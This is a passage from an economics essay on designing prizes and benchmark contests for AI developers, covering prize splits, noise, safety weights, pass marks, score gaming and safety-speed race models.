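A benchmark score averaged over hundreds of questions has light tails, which suggests that winner-take-all produces the most effort. Sales can be much more lopsided, and Drugov and Ryvkin give demand for books on Amazon as an example of a power law. But if luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it, the relevant noise is the logarithm of luck, and the logarithm of a power-law variable is exponentially distributed. Even very unequal sales might then only bring a market to the boundary between favoring winner-take-all and favoring a split prize.

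In the ratio contest with r = 1, total effort rose from 50 to 66.7 when a third developer joined. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, by Ryvkin and Drugov, shows that total effort can instead fall as competitors join if the shocks are heavy-tailed. With the power law in the table, it falls by 14 percent when a third developer joins.

In *Robust Tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2025) consider a sponsor that doesn't know the shape of the noise. They look for the split that gets the most effort under the worst possible noise, given a limit on how spread out the noise can be. They suggest that sponsors could realistically face this problem when technology is changing, such as when AI arrives in production. Their solution pays every rank but the last and keeps a distinct top prize. In a very large contest, a competitor that beats a fraction z of the field gets −ln(1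 − z) times the average prize, which is 4.6 times the average at the 99th percentile and 0.7 times at the median.

In small contests, such as those with three or four serious contenders, the robust split is close to winner-take-all. The possible loss of effort from using a single prize grows quickly with the number of competitors. If costs rise with the square of effort, the upper bound on this loss is 35.5 percent for four competitors and 98.9 percent for ten. These are worst cases over all permitted kinds of noise, and a sponsor with past test data could rule out many kinds.

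*Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies contests in which the sponsor also sets a minimum level of performance that competitors must reach to win anything. The best standard is at a peak of the distribution of performance, where results cluster and a little more effort is most likely to lift a competitor over the standard. If the distribution has a rising failure rate, the sponsor should give the whole prize to the best competitor that passes. If the failure rate is falling, the sponsor should split the prize equally among all that pass, which is the threshold rule in the earlier table of five division rules.

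### More noise, more effort

In the ratio contest, more noise means a lower r and less effort. Effort also falls when normally distributed noise has a higher variance. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows that higher variance does not always reduce effort.

One example has two possible distributions of luck, both between −1 and 1. The first is a triangle with its peak at zero, so most luck is close to average. The second is V-shaped, with no density at zero and the most at the two ends. The V has three times the variance of the triangle. Yet in a winner-take-all contest, it produces the same effort with two or three competitors, and more effort with four or more. If costs rise with the square of effort, the V produces 16 percent more effort with four competitors.

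Near ties again explain this. Under the V-shaped noise, competitors tend to be either very lucky or very unlucky, so several often finish close together at the top. A benchmark on which each system either finds the key trick or misses it might produce this kind of noise. Effort depends on how close rivals' scores are to each other, whereas variance measures how far scores are from the average.

Drugov and Ryvkin also give the condition under which more noise always means less effort. The gap between any two percentiles, such as the 60th and the 90th, must be at least as wide under noise X as under noise Y, and wider for some pairs. X then produces less effort than Y for any number of competitors and any split of the prize. If the condition fails, there is at least one contest in which X does not produce less effort. Stretching a distribution by a constant factor always satisfies the condition,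 which may be why the simpler rule seemed correct.

The theorem assumes identical competitors and enough noise for a symmetric equilibrium. With too little noise, some competitors drop out and effort falls. Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy found that total effort peaks at the smallest amount of noise that keeps everyone competing.

### Costs, private ability and attitudes to risk

Other theorems leave out noise in the scoring and find reasons to split the prize in the cost of effort.

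Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied risk-neutral contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals', and whose efforts the sponsor ranks without error. According to Drugov and Ryvkin's summary, a single prize is best for any distribution of ability if the cost of each further unit of effort stays constant (linear costs) or falls (concave costs). If it rises (convex costs), several prizes may be best. A single prize mainly motivates the ablest contestants, who with convex costs are already working so hard that further effort is costly. A second prize can draw more effort from the middle of the field, where further effort costs less.

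Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) reached a stronger result for identical, risk-neutral contestants who know everything about one another. With convex costs and no noise, winner-take-all gets the least average effort of any split that pays nothing for last place, and equal prizes for everyone but the last get the most. The argument goes as follows:

1. Without noise no fixed effort is stable, so contestants choose their effort at random.
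2. Competition removes all profit, so each contestant's average cost equals its average prize. With three contestants and a prize of 100, that is 33.3 under every split.
3. More unequal prizes lead contestants to spread their efforts more widely, between giving up and going all out.
4. With convex costs, the very high efforts are disproportionately expensive, so the same 33.3 buys less effort on average.

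If an effort of x costs x²/100, average effort is 50 under winner-take-all and 55.5 under the 50/50/0 split. If costs are linear, average effort is 33.3 under both.

These two splits rank in the opposite order in the ratio contest. Developers in that contest respond to a noisy test with moderate, predictable effort, while here the ranking discourages effort because it is too exact. The noisy model seems more accurate for AI developers with close scores on a finite set of questions. The exact model may fit a race with a clear finish, such as being first to pass a fixed test.

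Risk aversion also favours some splitting, though the effect can be small. Suppose developers value money at its square root, bear the cost of effort separately, and compete in the three-developer ratio contest with r = 1. Replacing each prize in the formula with its square root gives an effort, measured by its cost to the developer, of 2.22 for winner-take-all and 1.96 for 50/50/0. The best split, about 94/6/0, produces 2.29, only 3 percent more than a single prize. Proportional sharing no longer matches winner-take-all and produces 1.92. But these developers are much better off with the sure share it gives them, so a sponsor that needs to attract entrants may prefer proportional sharing.

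Competitors may also dislike losing more than they like winning. *The psychology of prizes* (2024) finds that more sharing becomes optimal as this loss aversion rises, regardless of the shape of the noise. In one of its examples, the best number of prizes rises from 7 to 11. With uniform noise, however, a single prize remains best no matter how strong the loss aversion is.

### Developers who choose their own noise

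An erratic method can help a developer that is behind, but evenly matched developers may gamble too, for example by using a training run on an untested design instead of improving one that works. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice in isolation. In its model, every competitor has the same fixed average performance and can choose any distribution of results with that average, as long as no result is below zero.

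Suppose there are three developers and this average is 100. In equilibrium, each developer's expected prize rises linearly with its result until the expected prize equals the top prize. If the relationship curved upward anywhere, a developer could gain by gambling between a higher and a lower result. Working out the distributions gives the following.

| | Winner-take-all | 50/50/0 |
|---|---|---|
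| Range of results | 0 to 300 | 0 to 150 |
| Median result | 75 | 112.5 |
| Standard deviation | 89 | 45 |
| Chance of a result below 25 | 29% | 9% |

Under winner-take-all, developers accept many poor results for a chance at a very high one. When the top two of three developers split the prize equally (50/50/0), each only needs to avoid coming last, so they choose results that are usually a little above average and occasionally bad. Developers take bigger gambles when there are more entrants. With ten developers and a single prize, the chance of a result below 25 rises to 66 percent. Fang and colleagues also tested the model in a laboratory, and the results mostly agreed with it.

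Some splits that look more equal encourage more gambling. Every developer gets at least the lowest prize, so only the amounts above it affect which gamble they choose. Changing the split from 70/30/0 to 60/30/10 moves 10 from the winner to the developer in last place. The amounts above the lowest prize are then 50, 20 and 0, about the same proportions as 71/29/0. Developers gamble slightly more because failure now loses them less money.

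Earlier models allowed only symmetric gambles, and their predictions were more extreme. In one that Fang and colleagues describe, by Gaba and co-authors (2004), competitors take as much risk as they can if fewer than half of them will win, and none if more than half will. Small changes to the prizes then have no effect unless they move the share of winners across one half. When asymmetric gambles are allowed, every increase in inequality above the lowest prize leads competitors to take more risk.

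*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) models competitors who choose both effort and risk. Its example is a contest for the best locomotive, held by a railway company in 1829. One entry was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable, while another used a new design that could have been extremely powerful or failed completely. In the model, a competitor's effort determines its average output, and it can then add any gamble that leaves that average unchanged, without more effort.

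Winner-take-all produces at least as much effort as any other split for every cost curve studied. With convex costs, the split makes no difference to effort. Under every split, competitors adjust their gambles until the expected prize rises in proportion to output, so the reward for a little more effort is the same. With three developers, a prize of 100 and the cost x²/100, each developer makes an effort of 40.8 under any split. Without gambles, each makes an effort of 50 under winner-take-all and 55.5 under a 50/50/0 split.

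The split still affects how widely the results vary. A sponsor who wants only the best product should prefer winner-take-all, because a wider spread of results produces a better winner, while one who dislikes variation may want to share the prize.

Kim and colleagues point out that their result for convex costs depends on gambles costing competitors nothing. Winner-take-all becomes the worst split for effort if taking extra risk is expensive, and strictly the best if reducing risk is expensive. For much of AI development, reducing risk is probably the expensive direction, because careful testing costs money and lowers the chance of a bad result. But taking risk can be expensive too, since novel designs can cost more than familiar ones.

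### Unequal developers

When one developer has an advantage, its rivals have less reason to try because they will probably lose anyway, and the leader has less reason to try because it will probably win. In the two-developer ratio contest, suppose A's effort has a larger weight than B's, and let p be A's resulting chance of winning. Each developer then spends r × 100 × p(1 − p). At r = 1, that is 25 each in an even contest, 22.2 if A wins two times in three, and 9 if A wins nine times in ten.

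A noisier test can increase effort when developers have unequal ability. Suppose output is ability plus effort plus normal noise, the cost of effort rises with its square, and A's ability is 2 points higher than B's. If the standard deviation of the difference between their noise terms rises from 1 to 2, near ties become more common and both developers more than double their effort. The same change would halve effort if their abilities were equal. Drugov and Ryvkin conclude that their theorem about spread-out noise does not extend to unequal competitors.

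With three or more developers, the split of the prize affects who works hardest. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player Strength and Effort in Contests*, assume that competitors have the same costs, that those costs rise steeply enough, and that stronger competitors have better distributions of skill. Under winner-take-all, stronger competitors work harder. If everyone except the last gets the same prize, stronger competitors do less. In an example with three competitors, from strongest to weakest, the efforts are 0.148, 0.133 and 0.107 under winner-take-all, and 0.195, 0.308 and 0.339 when only the last gets nothing. (The two examples use different cost functions, so only the order within each is meaningful.)

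Near ties also explain this result. Under winner-take-all, only near ties for first place matter, and strong competitors are in more of them. When everyone except the last-place competitor wins a prize, the near ties that matter are those for last place. In Giebe and Gürtler's example with four competitors and two equal prizes, the third-strongest competitor works hardest.

The result relies on a strict definition of "stronger", and a higher average skill is not enough to meet it. In one example, the competitor with the highest average skill puts in the least effort under winner-take-all. The result also depends on why a developer is stronger. If the reason is that effort costs it less, perhaps because it owns its chips, standard models predict that it will always work harder than its rivals.

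A dominant leader can also reverse the ratio contest's ranking of the splits. Suppose A is so far ahead that it is almost certain to come first with very little effort. Under winner-take-all, B and C have almost no chance of winning the prize, so total effort is close to zero. Under 50/50/0, B and C compete for the second prize of 50, and with r = 1 each spends 12.5.

### When the sponsor wants less effort

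A sponsor worried about a capability race wants less of the effort that the test ranks, so it would prefer the splits that lower effort in these models. An equal split reduces that effort to zero in all of them, but choosing among splits that still reward performance is harder.

In a close contest with light-tailed noise, spreading the prize reduces developers' effort, and moving a dollar from first place to last reduces it most. In the ratio contest, each developer's effort is 5.6 under a 40/40/20 split, compared with 13.9 under 50/50/0. The drawback is that money for last place goes to anyone who enters, including a developer that does nothing.

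A sponsor that won't pay for last place needs to know more about the contest before it can slow developers down. Replacing winner-take-all with a 50/50/0 split would increase effort if noise follows the power law in the earlier table, or if costs are convex and the test is nearly exact. It would also increase effort if one developer is far ahead, because the others could compete for the second prize. A noisier test reduces effort among close rivals but can increase it when one developer is far ahead.

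If developers can gamble freely and have convex costs, they put in the same effort under every split that pays nothing for last place. In the three-developer example, moving from winner-take-all to a 50/50/0 split still reduces the chance of a very poor result from 29 to 9 percent. A very poor result here means a low score on whatever the sponsor measures, so it is evidence about accidents only if the score includes safety.

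## Prizes that count both capability and safety

A sponsor that wants safe systems can add a safety test to the prize. Each developer then chooses how to divide its work between capability and safety by comparing how much an extra hour on each would improve its chances. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this choice for an employee whose employer can measure one part of the job well and another badly. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay rises with pupils' test scores in basic skills. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them.

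This happens only if the tasks compete for the same resources, so that an hour spent on one makes a further hour on the other more costly. Suppose the employer can't measure task 2 at all. The best reward per unit of measured performance on task 1 is then

reward = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + r × σ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C11 and C22 measure how quickly the cost of further effort rises on each task, and C12 measures how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The employee's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure of task 1.

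The ratio C12/C22 is the effort the employee takes from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. The numerator is the value of extra measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. If the tasks are equally valuable and the ratio is one half, the best reward is half what it would be without competition between the tasks, even if the measure of task 1 is exact. If C12 is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best reward is higher. Some safety work may be like this, such as making a system follow instructions more reliably.

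The remedy is to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage when the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks compete for the employee's attention. But they assume that employees will do some work without a bonus. The equivalent in a contest is to split the prize equally, and in the models of the previous section developers then make no effort at all. An equal split would protect safety work only if developers had their own reasons to do some, such as customer demand, legal liability or fear of a disaster that would also hurt them.

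### Putting a weight on safety

A contest can reward safety directly if the sponsor has some measure of it, however noisy. The numbers in the following example are invented. Two developers each choose capability effort c and safety effort s, at a cost of (c² + s²)/2, so work on one task does not make the other more expensive. A prize of 1 goes to the developer with the higher value of

score = w × s + (1 − w) × c + noise

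where w is the weight on safety. Both tests have independent normal noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for capability and 3 for safety. The weights multiply the noise as well as the effort, so the standard deviation of the combined noise is

σ = √(9w² + (1 − w)²)

When the developers are level, one more unit of score raises a developer's chance of winning by 0.282/σ. (This is the slope of the normal-noise formula for p_A at a tie, 0.399/(σ√2).) A unit of safety effort adds w to the score, and its cost at the margin is s. Setting gain equal to cost, and doing the same for capability, gives

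s = w × 0.282/σ and c = (1 − w) × 0.282/σ

| Weight on safety | Combined noise | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.094 |

A modest weight on safety is enough to get most of the safety effort this prize can produce. Safety effort reaches 71 percent of its maximum at w = 0.25 and 95 percent at w = 0.5. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.005 to safety effort and removes all the capability effort.

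Every choice of w satisfies

(c/0.282)² + (s/0.094)² = 1

which is a quarter of an ellipse. Near the capability end the curve is almost flat, so the first safety effort costs the sponsor very little. A weight of 0.1 reduces capability effort by about 5 percent and gets 32 percent of the maximum safety effort.

The maximum depends on the noise in the safety test and the size of the prize. If the sponsor cut the test's standard deviation from 3 to 1, both efforts at w = 0.5 would rise from 0.089 to 0.20. Capability effort rises too, because a noisy safety test also makes the more capable system less likely to win. A sponsor that wants to slow a capability race might therefore see some advantage in giving a noisy safety test a large weight.

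### When the same people and chips can do either job

The result changes if the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, with a cost of (c + s)²/2. An extra unit of effort then has the same cost on either task, but it adds w to the score if it goes to safety and 1 − w if it goes to capability. The developer therefore puts all its effort into the task with the larger weight.

At w = 0.25, capability effort has fallen by almost a third, to 0.20, but safety effort is still zero. As w passes 0.5, effort jumps from capability to safety. At exactly 0.5, total effort is 0.089, and any division of it between the two is an equilibrium. The extra noise in the safety test does not affect where the jump occurs, because it blurs the combined score by the same amount whatever the developer works on.

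Between these cases, the sponsor gets safety effort only if the prize puts enough weight on safety. If we add c × s/2 to the original cost, so that the tasks compete but are not interchangeable, developers do no safety work until w exceeds one third. At w = 0.5, they put 0.059 units of effort into each task.

*Strategic Ranking* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for applicants whose several skills count toward one score. With a linear score and constant returns to effort, each applicant works on a single skill. The final ranking follows the applicants' starting positions in their most important skill and can differ from their starting order on all the skills combined. Developers with different strengths could specialise in different tasks. With a safety weight of w = 0.4, a developer equally good at both tasks would work only on capability. A rival that gets twice as much safety from each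 hour would earn 0.8 per hour from safety and 0.6 from capability, so it would work only on safety.

Chips can switch tasks almost at once, so perfect substitution may be a fair approximation for computing power in the short run. It seems less accurate for staff, who have specialised skills, and for work where the easiest gains come first.

### One score, two prizes or a pass mark

A sponsor could pay a separate prize for each test instead of adding the scores together, or it could admit only developers that pass the safety test and then pay the most capable of them. The table shows these designs applied to the original example, in which the tasks do not compete. The strict pass mark is the safety level that developers reach in equilibrium, and the lenient pass mark is 3 points lower, which is one standard deviation of the noise in the safety test.

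| Design | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score, w = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Two separate prizes of 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
| Lenient pass mark, then a capability prize | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Strict pass mark, then a capability prize | 0.07 | 0.100 |

Rewarding the combined score produces 41 percent more capability effort and 41 percent more safety effort than offering two separate prizes. When the sponsor adds the two test scores, their independent errors partly cancel, whereas each separate prize depends on a single test with all of its noise. If the same luck affected both scores, this advantage would disappear.

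In the classic literature, this cancelling of noise is a key reason to prefer one multidimensional contest, according to Shandong University's summary of research by its economist Wang Zhewei. Wang finds that, when there is no noise, a combined contest also aligns incentives better and has rules that help weak participants, which puts more pressure on strong ones. According to a second summary from the university, *Performance Bundling in Multi-dimensional Competitions*, by Lu, Shen and Wang, also finds that a combined contest can lower the expected prize money needed for a given performance.

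Separate prizes do even worse when capability and safety effort are perfect substitutes. The noise in the safety test then makes a unit of safety effort a third as effective at winning as a unit of capability effort. Developers do no safety work until the safety prize is about three quarters of the total, whereas with a combined score it was enough to give safety half the weight.

Separate prizes have the advantage that different people can compete for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give stronger rewards to the worker whose performance is easier to measure. A safety prize open to outside researchers would be consistent with this finding, since those researchers have no capability work to distract them. However, the prize would not ensure that developers adopt the results.

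With more than two tests, the sponsor can also pay developers according to how many tests each one wins. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies which rule of this kind gets the most total effort from two developers when each test is a separate ratio contest. If the rule must treat both developers alike, the best rule gives the whole prize to a developer that leads by enough tests and otherwise splits it equally.

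Suppose evenly matched developers compete on three tests. If each test pays a third of the prize, an extra win is worth 1/3. If the whole prize goes to whoever wins at least two tests, an extra win matters only when the other two are split, which happens half the time, so it is worth 1/2 on average. Effort is therefore 50 percent higher. If one developer has a large cost advantage, the best rule pays the full prize only for winning all three tests and splits it otherwise, which gives the weaker developer a reason to try. By Fan and colleagues' formula, with r = 1/2 on each test, this rule becomes the best one at a cost ratio of about 14.

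They guarantee a stable equilibrium for three tests under every such rule only if r is at most 1/2, which means the tests must be quite noisy. Developers in this model also put the same effort into each test, because all the tests are equally decisive and effort on one doesn't affect the cost of effort on another. The model therefore can't show what happens to a noisy safety test alongside two precise capability tests.

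A sponsor might go further and pay only a developer that comes first on every test. *Intermediate prizes in multi dimensional contests* (2024) shows that with enough competitors, this rule has no equilibrium in which all developers choose the same fixed efforts. Adding prizes for winning single tests makes such an equilibrium possible, and expected effort rises with the value of those prizes.

In the table, the strict pass mark produces the most safety effort, partly because a developer that fails while its rival passes loses the whole prize. But both developers fail it a quarter of the time, and then nobody gets the prize. The lenient mark leaves the prize unpaid only 2.5 percent of the time, but extra safety work has less effect because most developers would pass anyway.

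The case for a pass mark is strongest when safety and capability efforts are perfect substitutes. If the safety test were exact and required s = 0.1, each developer would spend 0.1 on safety and 0.182 on capability. The combined score can't produce a stable mixture, because developers would put all their effort into one task or the other. However, each unit of safety the pass mark requires displaces a unit of capability.

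In a race, however, developers may take the resources for safety from work other than capability research. In Gan's model, when every laboratory has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the laboratories put all the rest into capability research. Its share rises from 50 to 75 percent, and nothing is left for customers. The risk of catastrophe falls, but the faster race cancels part of the reduction. When Gan instead assumes that safety work is more effective, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction. These figures depend on the model's inputs, including its assumption that serving customers adds nothing to the final payoff.

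### Mistakes at the pass mark

A noisy pass mark lets some unsafe systems through and rejects some safe ones. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The chance of passing is then

Φ((true level − 80)/3)

This has the same form as the chance of winning in Azrieli and Chambers' model with additive noise, except that the cutoff is fixed. The table shows the chance of passing under three testing rules, assuming the noise is independent across attempts.

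| True safety level | One attempt | Best of three attempts | Average of nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 16% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 79 | 37% | 75% | 16% |
| 81 | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 83 | 84% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Letting developers retake the test and keep their best score makes safe systems more likely to pass, but it also raises from 16 to 40 percent the chance that a system three points below the threshold passes. Averaging the scores makes it less likely that a safe system fails or an unsafe one passes. It doesn't correct an error that all nine attempts share, such as a type of harm that none of them tests for.

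The sponsor can also raise the pass mark. At 83, a system with a true score of 77 has only about a 2 percent chance of passing a single attempt. But a system with a true score of 81, which meets the original standard, would fail three times in four. The best pass mark depends on how much worse it is to admit an unsafe system than to exclude a safe one.

A pass mark also affects how safe developers try to make their systems. If the test is exact, no developer has a reason to go above the pass mark of 80, but noise gives them a reason to aim higher. Suppose passing is worth 100 to a developer and each point of safety costs 5. The developer keeps making its system safer until another point would raise its chance of passing by only 5 percentage points. This happens at a safety level of 84.2, where the system passes 92 percent of the time.

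This target does not depend on where the developer starts, so true safety levels bunch just above the line. A developer that starts at 70 and one that starts at 78 both stop at 84.2. One that starts at 90 does nothing more, and one that starts more than about 14 points below the line gives up because passing would take too much effort. Measured scores are more spread out than true levels, so the bunching may be hard to see in the results.

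A more accurate test can make this bunching worse. If the standard deviation of the noise falls from 3 to 1, the developer aims for 82.0 instead of 84.2, although it passes more often. Much more noise doesn't help either. With a standard deviation of 7, a developer that starts at 70 does best to spend nothing, and it passes by luck about 8 percent of the time.

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose adding a reward for exceeding the required safety level. A regulator rejects any model below that level, pairs the rest at random, and gives the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. They prove that developers then aim above the required level. In their numerical comparisons, compliance is 20 percent higher and participation 15 percent higher than under simpler rules. In the core model, spending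 determines a system's safety level exactly, and the regulator can measure that level without noise.

Noise would weaken the premium's effect but not eliminate it. In the example with a pass mark of 80 and a standard deviation of 3, a premium of 20 for the safer of two similar developers would raise their target from 84.2 to about 85.1.

It may also happen that nobody passes. Drugov and colleagues give the example of the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by the US defence research agency. The best vehicle covered 7.32 miles of the 142-mile course. DARPA wanted to speed up work on driverless vehicles, and a contest without a winner could still do that. The same outcome would do much more harm to a company that needs approval to sell its product.

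A shortlist avoids this problem by admitting a fixed number of the best entrants. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) studies such contests for a designer who wants either the best single performance or the highest total. In its model, the designer only has to choose the length of the shortlist and the number of equal prizes. The safety drawback is that a shortlist always fills, even if every entrant is dangerous.

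### Cheap ways to raise a score

So far we have assumed that a higher score means more of something the sponsor wants, but scores can also rise without that. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to the state's tests to improve her rating. Developers may be able to do something similar legally, such as by tuning a system to the style of a known test.

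Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, divide effort into creative work, which needs expertise, and mechanistic work, such as trying thousands of standard settings until the score improves. Contestants differ in ability, and higher ability makes only creative work more productive. Both raise the score, and an hour of each costs the same, but only creative work benefits the sponsor. Better AI tools make mechanistic work more productive.

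Mechanistic and creative work both have diminishing returns, so contestants usually do some of each. Competition leads the least able contestants to do more mechanistic work but no more creative work, a response that Qiu and colleagues call performance manipulation. More able contestants do more of both. If AI tools become good enough, even the most able contestants do only mechanistic work, and the ranking no longer reflects ability.

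Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to weaken rewards, but Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes. A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose b hours of mechanistic work add 2√b points and each hour of creative work adds half a point. A contestant spends the first four hours on mechanistic work, since each adds more than half a point, and every later hour on creative work. If a small incentive leads the contestant to work three hours, none are creative. If a larger incentive leads to six hours of work, two are creative. But if better tools double the return to mechanistic work, creative work begins only after 16 hours, so all six hours are mechanistic.

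The two recommendations differ because of what the score includes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the neglected task adds nothing to measured performance, so a stronger reward pulls effort away from it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the neglected task raises the score, and a stronger reward can push contestants past the point where easier work is their best option. Steeper prizes for a capability score that ignores safety would still draw resources away from safety.

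The result favouring steeper prizes compares two prize lists only if every gap between neighbouring ranks is at least as large in one as in the other. It covers a move from 60/30/10 to 70/30/0, which widens both gaps, but not a move from 60/30/10 to winner-take-all, which shrinks the gap between second and third place from 20 to zero. The theorem therefore does not show that winner-take-all is best. Although steeper prizes reduce the range of contestants who do only mechanistic work, those who remain in that range do at least as much of it as before.

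Qiu and colleagues compared the model with 28 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in 1,355 contestants' published code. Within the same competition, experts used 0.41 more creative techniques than non-experts, who averaged about 0.9. The two groups used about the same number of mechanistic techniques. This fits the model's prediction about ability, but it doesn't test whether steeper prizes reduce manipulation. Only about 3 percent of entries had public code. When a stronger language model checked the techniques labelled creative, it gave the same label to 63 percent of them.

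The same distinction may apply to safety tests. A developer can raise its score by training a system to refuse the particular requests in the test, or by finding and fixing the reason the system accepts dangerous requests. If training on known requests takes much less effort, giving safety more weight in the prize could mostly improve test scores rather than safety.

### Holding rivals back

A developer can also win by lowering a rival's score. Suppose each developer in the two-developer example with w = 0 can reduce the other's score by a, at a cost of a²/2. This helps as much as raising its own score by a, so each puts 0.282 of effort into capability and another 0.282 into sabotage. The sabotage cancels out, and each developer is worse off by its cost of 0.04.

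Narrowing the gap between the prizes reduces both sabotage and capability effort. If the sponsor pays 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser, both fall by half. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Edward Lazear's argument that firms should have smaller pay differences where cooperation among workers matters. Sabotage is also less attractive when there are many developers, since harming one rival leaves the others unaffected, while a higher score helps against all of them.

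Among AI developers, the most common form of sabotage may be withholding help. A developer that discovers a better safety method could easily share it, but under a combined score or a safety prize, sharing raises its rivals' chances of winning. A fixed payment to every developer that passes a safety test would remove this reason for secrecy. The reason would remain if passing only qualified developers to compete for a capability prize, because when one of two equal developers passes, its chance of winning is 50 percent if the other also passes and 100 percent if the other fails.

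## Race models in which a developer trades safety for speed

A sponsor that tests for safety can reward developers for it, but many accounts of AI competition include no such reward. In these accounts, a developer that skips precautions finishes sooner, and the only penalty is the disaster that may follow. In the simplest models, each developer either decides once how much safety to give up or follows one fixed strategy for the whole race.

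### Safety subtracted from the score

Much of the later work builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers build nothing, so their precautions have no effect on the risk.

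A developer values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.3 higher than B's, and both know it. If A chooses safety s, B can match A's score with a safety of s − 0.3. By going slightly lower B wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − 0.3. If B lets A win, it expects (1 − e) × s. B therefore holds back as long as

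(1 − e) × s ≥ s − 0.3

which simplifies to s ≤ 0.3/e. A wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so in equilibrium

leader's safety = min(1, lead / e)

At e = 1, A's safety is 0.3 and the chance of a disaster is 70 percent. At e = 0.6, A's safety is 0.5. B could then win with a safety just under 0.2, but its payoff would also be just under 0.2, and it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing. If A raised its safety to 0.6, B would overtake, because it would get almost 0.3 from winning and only 0.24 from losing.

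These probabilities are useful only for comparing cases. In the model, disaster is certain for a developer that takes no precautions, and each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by exactly one unit.

### Enmity as the part of the prize that losers do not share

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. The same algebra also applies to money. If a success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, e is the part of the winner's reward that losers do not share. A profit-sharing pledge such as the Windfall Clause would lower e to the extent that rivals benefited from it.

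When a sponsor divides a fixed prize, any increase in the loser's share reduces the winner's. If everyone receives nothing after a disaster, only the ratio of the two shares matters, and e = 1 − (loser's share / winner's share). A lead of 0.3 gives the following results.

| Split between winner and loser | e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 75/25 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 55% |
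| 60/40 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Giving the loser the first 25 lowers the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points, and giving it another 15 lowers it by a further 45. A small amount of sharing may therefore do little in this model, even though a large amount nearly removes the risk.

Developers also have reasons beyond the prize to avoid a disaster. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize of 100, and each developer also values staying in business at 100. The winner then has 200, the loser has 100, and a developer hit by a disaster has nothing, so e is 0.5 and A's safety is 0.6 without any sharing. If developers already fear a disaster, there is less danger for a sharing rule to remove.

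### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues then average over many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. They compare races in which the teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's.

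If n teams know nothing, they all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its system more dangerous in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. Setting d × s × e/μ equal to d/n gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if that is smaller. When each team knows only its own capability x, the same reasoning gives a safety of x / (e × n − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas.

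| Teams, μ and e | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Each entry is the probability of a disaster. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, and reducing enmity between teams always lowers it. When every team's capability is known to all, the risk comes from close races, because a team with a small lead has to cut safety to keep it. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut safety, so the risk comes from races in which every team is weak.

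Adding teams usually increases the risk because it shrinks the average lead between the top two, which is μ/(n + 1). The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability.

### A small cut that decides the race

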